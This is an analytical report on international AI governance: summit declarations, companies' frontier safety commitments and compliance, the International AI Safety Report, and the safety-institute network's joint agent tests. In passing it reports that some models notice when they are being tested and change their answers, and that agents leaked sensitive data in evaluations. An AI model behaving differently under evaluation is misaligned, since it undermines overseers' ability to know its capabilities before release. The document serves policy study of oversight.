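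The charge of a turn towards industry fits New Delhi better than Paris. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies took "action" in the summit's title to mean AI adoption, and Bologa recalls a main stage full of spending plans. But the Paris statement is mostly about public-interest AI, energy and work, so the charge applies more to what happened on stage than to the statement.

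Defenders of the change of focus argue that the early agenda belonged to a few rich countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, made this case before the Paris summit. It argued that many countries worried most about missing out on AI, so openness and innovation would attract them more than talk of future risks. It added that France had to show it was not simply protecting its own AI companies. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from another American think tank, also attributes the change to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of exclusion. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

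The number of endorsers supports the defenders, although it is weak evidence of enthusiasm because the New Delhi declaration requires nothing of the governments that endorse it. Their description of the early agenda is less accurate, because development was part of it from the start. Governments at Bletchley Park wrote about the digital divide, help for developing countries and the United Nations development goals, and in Seoul they gave inclusivity its own section of the Ministerial Statement.

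*Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, describes the change as a move from long-term existential risks to immediate concerns. This fits the Paris statement, in which governments mentioned human rights, gender equality and consumer protection. It does not fit the New Delhi declaration, in which governments mentioned none of these, nor bias, discrimination or privacy. The Bletchley Declaration has more on present-day harms than the New Delhi one, although critics of "existential" talk like it least.

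Research ICT Africa, an African policy institute, has sympathies on both sides. It welcomed the wider agenda and argued that discussions of AI safety often overlook harms already common in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The New Delhi declaration does not mention those harms either. The institute called the declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and found little in it about how poorer countries would obtain computing power or capital.

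Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" because the most important thing was that there were any at all, and he wanted countries to build binding commitments on them. But the wording gives them little to build on, since taking note of a charter does not commit a government to it.

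A declaration is also only part of a summit, and it contains only what governments were willing to endorse together, which is less than they discussed. Brookings found that safety was still under discussion in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio presented the new international scientific report on AI safety. A separate set of voluntary commitments there dealt partly with testing AI systems in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

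### Breadth against precision

A precise clause gives each government a reason to refuse, so a refusal becomes more likely as more governments take part. Suppose each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a particular clause, such as a duty to test models before release. The chance that all accept it is 0.95 to the power of the number of governments, or about 57 per cent for 11 governments, 24 per cent for 28, 5 per cent for 60 and less than 1 per cent for 91. A host that wants every government to sign will therefore cut such clauses until few remain.

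In practice, many small states follow a larger partner instead of deciding independently, and a host can publish a declaration without the objectors. But the calculation still shows why declarations tend to get vaguer as more countries join.

The New Delhi declaration is the most widely endorsed and also the vaguest, as this reasoning predicts. The day before it appeared, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration without contradicting itself, because the declaration does not establish any governance.

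The other cases fit less well. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement had almost the same number of endorsers, yet the Seoul statement is much more precise. China endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration, so which governments endorse a text may matter more than how many do. At the Seoul summit, the leaders were a smaller group than the ministers but wrote less precise texts on severe risk, perhaps because leaders leave technical detail to ministers.

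The Paris statement contained little about risk, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it. The Trump administration disliked its language on inclusion and sustainability, so vagueness about risk was not enough to win its support. With so few declarations, each from a different host and political moment, a trade-off between specific language and wide support is plausible but far from proven.

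A declaration's subject matter also affects its precision. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. Before the Paris summit, they warned that covering general AI issues could draw the series into disputes such as those over social media. They conceded that a series devoted only to safety might look preoccupied with the negatives. They therefore proposed a two-part summit whose political declarations would concentrate on advanced AI.

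Governments can also keep a declaration broad and put more demanding promises in an annex for those willing to make them. The leaders in Seoul annexed their Statement of Intent to the declaration, though the same eleven parties agreed to both. In Paris, some signatories founded the public-interest platform while others only endorsed the statement. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text has an annex on severe risk from frontier AI.

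## Safety pledges by AI companies and whether they were kept

Companies made the most specific promises about severe risk at the AI summits. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting its own rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

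### Why companies make promises at summits

Britain and South Korea could not order an American or Chinese company to write safety rules, but they could offer publicity. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included statements from people at 13 of the 16 signatories and praise from researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. A smaller developer like Cohere benefits from appearing on the same list as Google and OpenAI, whatever the list commits it to.

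Companies also had reason to please governments that might regulate them, because a voluntary promise can help persuade ministers that a law can wait, or influence what goes into it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the press release that the commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio said that regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The British government seemed in less of a hurry to regulate. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that the technology ministry, when asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

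Companies, like governments, are more willing to make promises together because each fears being the only one to hold back. Most leading American developers signed the pledge in Seoul, but Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer to do so, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has ever signed it.

The Paris deadline made the promise easier to check than the one made earlier at Bletchley Park, where four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly. Outsiders had to rely on journalists to learn this.

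### What the signatories promised

AGORA's database of AI policy documents has an unofficial copy of the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without safeguards, explain how they chose these thresholds, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them.

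METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which sets a threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

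The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. This is the strongest promise in the commitments, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead.

The other points are mostly about accountability. Signatories would assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking them. If details were too sensitive to publish, signatories would share them with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

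The companies gave themselves considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, although it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to report. The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish their reasons for any changes.

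Four more companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the number of signatories to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the date, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four as NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Who published a framework

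METR's first comparison of company policies, in August 2024, covered three companies. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI on its own devices. The other 11 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft.

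In December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, because NVIDIA had since published one. It still listed the other six companies' frameworks as missing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are added.

Three of the six companies are Chinese, and the others are American, French and Emirati. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, had said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral had still published nothing when evidence collection for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ended on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

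The deadline seems to have worked, at least for a while. The number of frameworks rose from three to 11 in the seven months around the Paris summit, then to 12 in the following nine months. Some companies might have published anyway, since the EU's rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. But the slowdown after Paris is what one would expect if the summit deadline had prompted companies to publish. There was no secretariat to pursue companies that missed the deadline, and governments in Paris only "noted" the commitments.

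Company size and scrutiny probably mattered too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on a separate set of pledges that they began making to the American government in July 2023. The six highest scorers, all at 66 per cent or more, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on writing safety frameworks. All six have published a framework under the Seoul commitments, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The Forum's advice may have helped, but its members are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the field.

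### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the text of all 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

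The criteria are demanding, and the team calls them aspirational. But a company that adopted the best existing clause for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so all of the companies could have made stronger promises. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

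Of the 12 frameworks METR compared, nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both halting conditions, although the Seoul signatories had promised neither to develop nor to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. By that count, six of 20 signatories had put the central Seoul promise into their own rules by December 2025. This count is generous, because METR recorded whether a condition was present but did not grade how firm it was. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies used discretionary wording for steps as serious as a pause.

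The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ran a broader assessment. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers from five of the companies. No company got an overall grade above C+. The strict grading is unsurprising, since several panel members, including Stuart Russell, are known for warning about extreme risks.

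The table combines METR's findings, the SaferAI scores and the panel's grades for safety frameworks alone. The last column is based on newer versions of several frameworks, including Anthropic's.

| Signatory | Halting conditions, December 2025 | Score for the text, 2025 | Panel grade, mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Development and deployment | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Development and deployment | 33% | C+ |
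| G42 | Development and deployment | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Development and deployment | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Development and deployment | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Development and deployment | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Deployment only | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Deployment only | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | Development only | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Development only | 11% | Not graded |
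| Naver | Deployment only | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Neither | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No framework | Not graded | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | Not graded | F |

### Whether companies follow their frameworks

SaferAI's scores do not show whether a company follows a strict framework or behaves more carefully than a vague one requires, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute did ask about implementation, and it lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. These ratings rest partly on the companies' own survey answers, which the Institute could not verify.

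Some evidence suggests that the thresholds affect what companies do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that treated its framework only as publicity would have little reason to announce this.

xAI is the clearest case of the opposite. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document on a model's tests and limits), even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds which the company removed from the final version. On cyber tests, Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

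It is unclear whether OpenAI's practice met the pledge made at Seoul. The company indicated to the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before "deploying" a model but did not specify whether giving it to their own staff counts. This omission matters because a model with dangerous cyber skills could do harm inside a company too.

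Outsiders could check compliance more systematically. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a review that begins by listing every commitment in a framework. The reviewer can then grade the company on each commitment directly, but vague ones leave much to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can translate the commitments into "controls", which are routines that someone can inspect. For example, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy, with each approval logged.

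Few companies had invited that kind of inspection. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

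According to the Indian news site Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a way to keep what had worked and to be more open about its decisions. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external reviews of them, and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic lists three further versions up to 26 May, and METR's *Published company policies* shows a fourth after that.

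The Future of Life Institute examined the late April version of Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to justify releasing a model partly by comparing the model's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors. When this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it. One of the Institute's reviewers described the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to the "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

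A serious argument for the revision is that if Anthropic stopped alone while less careful companies went on, those companies would build the most capable models, and the world might be no safer. This assumes that others would not follow Anthropic's example and that Anthropic would use its position at the frontier well. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

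Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment depends on how one reads it. On a plain reading it did, or at least reserved the right to, because the signatories' promise to halt had no condition about rivals. But the company has two defences based on the wording. First, signatories may base their thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", so a company could count only the risk it adds to what competitors already cause, and would then rarely cross its own threshold. Second, the signatories described all eight of their points, including the promise to halt, as approaches that might evolve as long as they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did.

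If the second defence is right, the companies promised in Seoul only to explain themselves when they changed their minds. The British government, however, announced in a press release that leading companies had committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, and Bengio welcomed their commitment to "halt" such models. The signatories named no body to interpret the text, so no one has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

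OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. By the middle of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in both China and the United States stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Although these companies had signed the same text in Seoul, they were not convinced that their rivals would stop when it mattered.

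### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which global frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket had agreed to voluntarily. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, participants would help governments understand how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and would evaluate AI systems across languages and contexts. The minister described the usage data as "anonymised and aggregated insights", according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

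Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls both New Delhi pledges "safety commitments", which overstates what the companies promised. Testing in more languages can improve safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But in Seoul the companies promised to restrict themselves, which could include not building a model at all, while in New Delhi they promised to share information and to test their products in the languages of more customers, which many of them had commercial reasons to do anyway.

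The usage data could still be valuable, since companies know far more than labour ministries about what people do with chatbots. But the companies would choose what to aggregate, and the press accounts mention no deadline.

### From voluntary promise to law

Some legislators have made safety frameworks compulsory. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it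 has committed to giving one to the AI Office.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar provisions but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

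These laws add the enforcement that the Seoul commitments lacked, but companies still write most of the rules that the state enforces. This gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a precise promise is easier to violate. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, so California's fines probably apply to violations of that document and not of the voluntary policy from which the company removed its commitment to pause.

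GovAI credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for all three laws, but this does not show that the Seoul summit caused them. The EU's member governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies announced their commitments, so the commitments could have influenced only the later code of practice. The American laws came after the summit, but legislators could have learned about thresholds and safeguards from the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2023.

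The Seoul summit's most likely contribution was to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. Afterward, a company that had promised to publish one could hardly tell legislators that doing so was unworkable, since a dozen developers had managed it. Stronger evidence that the summit influenced legislation would be a drafter citing the Seoul commitments, or a law copying something found only in them.

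The Seoul promise to halt has only partly become law. California requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, which is a duty to have a procedure. Signatories to the EU code must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they deem its systemic risks acceptable. This is much closer to the Seoul wording, although the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. Anthropic signed the code, so it may now have a firmer duty to stop under European rules than under its own policy.

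## The scientific report and the network of safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, each company kept the right to decide how dangerous its own models were. By then governments were building two other sources of judgement about AI's risks, the International AI Safety Report and a network of safety institutes. The report regularly reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The institutes are state bodies that test models. Both the report and the network have continued since the British and American governments that launched them left office.

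### A report commissioned at Bletchley Park

Governments at Bletchley Park agreed to develop an independent international report on frontier AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it and supplied the staff, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). When the UK government announced the report's working rules in February 2024, it said it had taken inspiration from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

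Those rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair more power than anyone has at the IPCC. Bengio picks the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. The writers summarise existing research and may not recommend policies. The countries invited to Bletchley Park, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD can each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice per edition. If the panel's members cannot agree, the chair decides, and dissenters may have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix.

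Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so a few of them can hold up a sentence for days. They do not have to approve Bengio's report, so none of them can delay it this way, but they can also disown it easily.

About half of the panel's 28 country nominees held government posts, according to the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The United States nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and China a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone.

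Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The panel, campaign groups, 24 senior advisers and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, then commented on a combined draft (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers had to consider these comments but could reject them.

Bengio alone chooses the writers, and he has warned for years that AI could threaten human survival, a fear that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has called "complete B.S." The list of contributors is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that he chooses people who agree with him. It includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might rapidly speed up its own development.

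The writers' geographic distribution is harder to defend. Nearly all 33 work in Europe or North America, and none of their listed institutions is in Africa, Latin America or India. Panel members from Kenya, Brazil and India can object to drafts but do not write them.

### Editions and updates

| Date | Edition | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Interim report, for the Seoul summit | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
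| 29 January 2025 | First full edition, for the Paris summit | Wide range of risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities, including models that notice when someone is testing them |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Risk management and technical safeguards |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition, for the New Delhi summit | Only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

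The interim report involved 75 experts, according to *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues. The 2026 edition involved over 100.

The most common complaint about the report is that a yearly review cannot keep up with AI. Its leaders agree, and in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing the first Key Update. That update dealt partly with models that notice they are being tested and change their answers, which makes it harder for developers to know what a model can do before they release it (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The second, on safeguards, followed six weeks later (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

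The updates are a partial remedy. Both came more than eight months after the first edition, and each covered only a few subjects. Policymakers who wanted a full assessment still had to wait a year.

Bengio and his team also narrowed the report in 2026, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Some subjects close to frontier risk also get little space. The 2026 edition has sections on jobs and human autonomy but none devoted to concentration of power, although in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he named the use of AI to entrench monopolies or politicians as a neglected problem.

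### How the writers record a disagreement

Since the interim edition, the UK government has promised that the report will show where experts disagree. One of the sharpest disputes is over how fast AI will improve up to 2030, because the answer affects nearly every other judgement about risk.

The 2026 edition describes three plausible paths for AI progress. Progress could slow or stop, for example if developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its recent rate, in which case AI systems could complete well-defined software tasks that take an engineer several days. Or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The edition draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert prediction. Current trends are consistent with continued improvement, according to the report, but it does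 not predict which path progress will take.

The summary presents the experts' disagreement as a range of outcomes. Nobody has to concede, and ministers get a short list of futures to plan for. But the summary omits how many experts expect each outcome. The range also runs from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, so almost nothing that happens could prove it wrong.

Bengio answers that governments and companies should prepare for every plausible scenario. This works for cheap measures that help in all three scenarios, such as a system for reporting AI accidents. It is less helpful for expensive measures, such as delaying the release of new models, which may be worth the cost only if progress is fast. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but one that waits for proof may act too late. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

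### The United States withholds its name

Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final one. The published panel lists are consistent with his account. The July 2025 panel had nominees or vacant seats for 30 countries, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29, along with members nominated by the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States is the only country on the first list but not the second, and China is on both.

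The reason for the refusal is not known, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment. The American government may have disliked the contents, or it may have refused as part of its wider retreat from international bodies, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

How much the refusal matters depends on what backing the report involves. AAP's press release on the second Key Update describes the report as "backed by" more than 30 countries and organisations, but a government backs it by nominating a panel member. According to the report's disclaimer, its contents do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. Germany and Kenya have therefore not endorsed its findings as they would a summit declaration.

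The American refusal to endorse the report did not take away much expertise, because researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write it and the largest American developers reviewed it. But the report could no longer claim to represent the government with the most power over frontier companies. Later that month, the same government endorsed the much vaguer New Delhi declaration.

### Ten institutes in a network

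The network that leaders had hoped for in the Seoul Statement of Intent first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the American government. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul text but are not members, and Kenya joined without signing it.

The network's "institutes" are different kinds of body. The European Union's member is the AI Office, a regulator that can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Most of the others are small technical bodies that depend on developers' cooperation. Britain gave its institute's predecessor an initial £100 million, while the American institute received $10 million in 2024 and Japan's had about 23 staff. Australia announced its institute in November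 2025, a year after joining the network.

Even so, these bodies have a good reason to work together. Suppose institutes in London and Tokyo test the same model for dangerous knowledge and get different scores. The model may behave differently in Japanese, or one team may have written better prompts or allowed more attempts at each question. Until the institutes know how much their methods differ, neither government can rely on the other's result.

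### A joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a larger one in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Nine of the ten members took part in the agent test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States did not.

Britain's institute led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore's led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the Singapore-led strand, in which testers ran two models as agents in nine languages. Two other models rated the agents' behaviour, and then people rated the same behaviour, so the design tested both the agents and the automatic judges. Reliable automatic judges would matter a great deal, because a small institute cannot pay people to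 read thousands of agent transcripts in every language its citizens speak.

That comparison is weaker because the human raters could see the judges' verdicts while they worked. People tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen, so the judges may have looked more accurate than they were.

The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the scores as secondary. They found, however, that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. Most earlier research had focused on criminals who trick a model into giving up secrets.

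The institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed this up together in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee join a company, and looked for five kinds of leak. For example, an agent might not recognise that a password is sensitive, or might not notice that a recipient works outside the company. Each institute contributed scenarios, simulated tools and scoring rules.

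The joint exercises seem to have stopped there. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looked for a later one in 2026 and found none.

### From safety to measurement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes this as one of several such changes. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to serve as industry's main contact in the government, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission, as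 given on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the same, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

Officially, the network's new name reflected its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* adds that testing builds public trust, which helps people adopt AI. Another reason may have been that the Trump administration could more easily stay in a network for measurement than in one for safety. The United States is still a member, which is consistent with this explanation.

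The joint tests had always been partly about method, so the new name also describes much of the network's earlier work. The change is clearer in what members have and have not agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from San Diego, including that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages.

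Eighteen months after the Seoul summit, the institutes had not settled whether their tests should include a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm in the real world. Without one, nobody can tell whether an AI model's score of 80 per cent on a set of virology questions, for example, should worry a health ministry. Ministers in Seoul had wanted to identify thresholds at which risks become severe, which is impossible without some such account.

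None of the eight points deals directly with models that recognise when they are being tested, although the first Key Update had raised the problem two months earlier. Two of the recommended practices, reading transcripts and building realistic test environments, might help testers catch such models. The institute said the list was not exhaustive.

The network's members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, aimed at independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make two tests comparable, get a model to perform at its best, and keep records. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on existing publications, above all the American NIST AI 800-2. American methods have therefore shaped the network's main text, even though the American institute did not take part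 in the last joint test.

### Who lets the institutes test

Shared methods are of little use to an institute that cannot access the models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute did, "because they're American companies". The administration had told both companies to withhold the models until it judged them secure.

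The policy lasted only a few weeks. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access. *The Telegraph* had reported the administration's reversal the day before (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

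Britain and the United States belong to the same network, but membership gave Britain no right to test anything. Britain regained access through bilateral lobbying, and a smaller member such as Kenya would have far less to bargain with.

### One institute behind both

Britain's AI Security Institute is central to both the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. It has coordinated the network since December 2025 and supplied nine of the 14 people in the 2026 report's secretariat. The other five came from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio advises. In 2025 the UK government said it would run the secretariat only until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. A year later the secretariat had not moved, and the British state owned the report's copyright.

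Both projects therefore depend on a single budget. If a British government cut the institute or limited it to national security work, the report would lose most of its staff and the network would lose its coordinator. Governments that distrust Britain may also doubt how independent the work is.

The main safeguard is that the chair and the writers, none of them British officials, control the report's contents. Britain also publishes the report under an open licence, so anyone may copy and translate it. The arrangement also has a practical justification, since the report might not have been ready for Seoul or Paris if the 30 countries had first negotiated a neutral home for the secretariat.

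### What governments have done with them

Many governments have welcomed the report, but it is much harder to show that it changed a decision. For example, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition in which he singled out "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments as practical ways to reduce serious failures. The New Delhi summit declaration, which his government published less than three weeks later, includes neither.

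Governments can also use the report to advertise what they already do. China Daily, a state newspaper, highlighted the report's discussion of China's AI safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Chinese readers may learn more about frontier risk from this coverage, but it is not evidence that the report changed Chinese policy.

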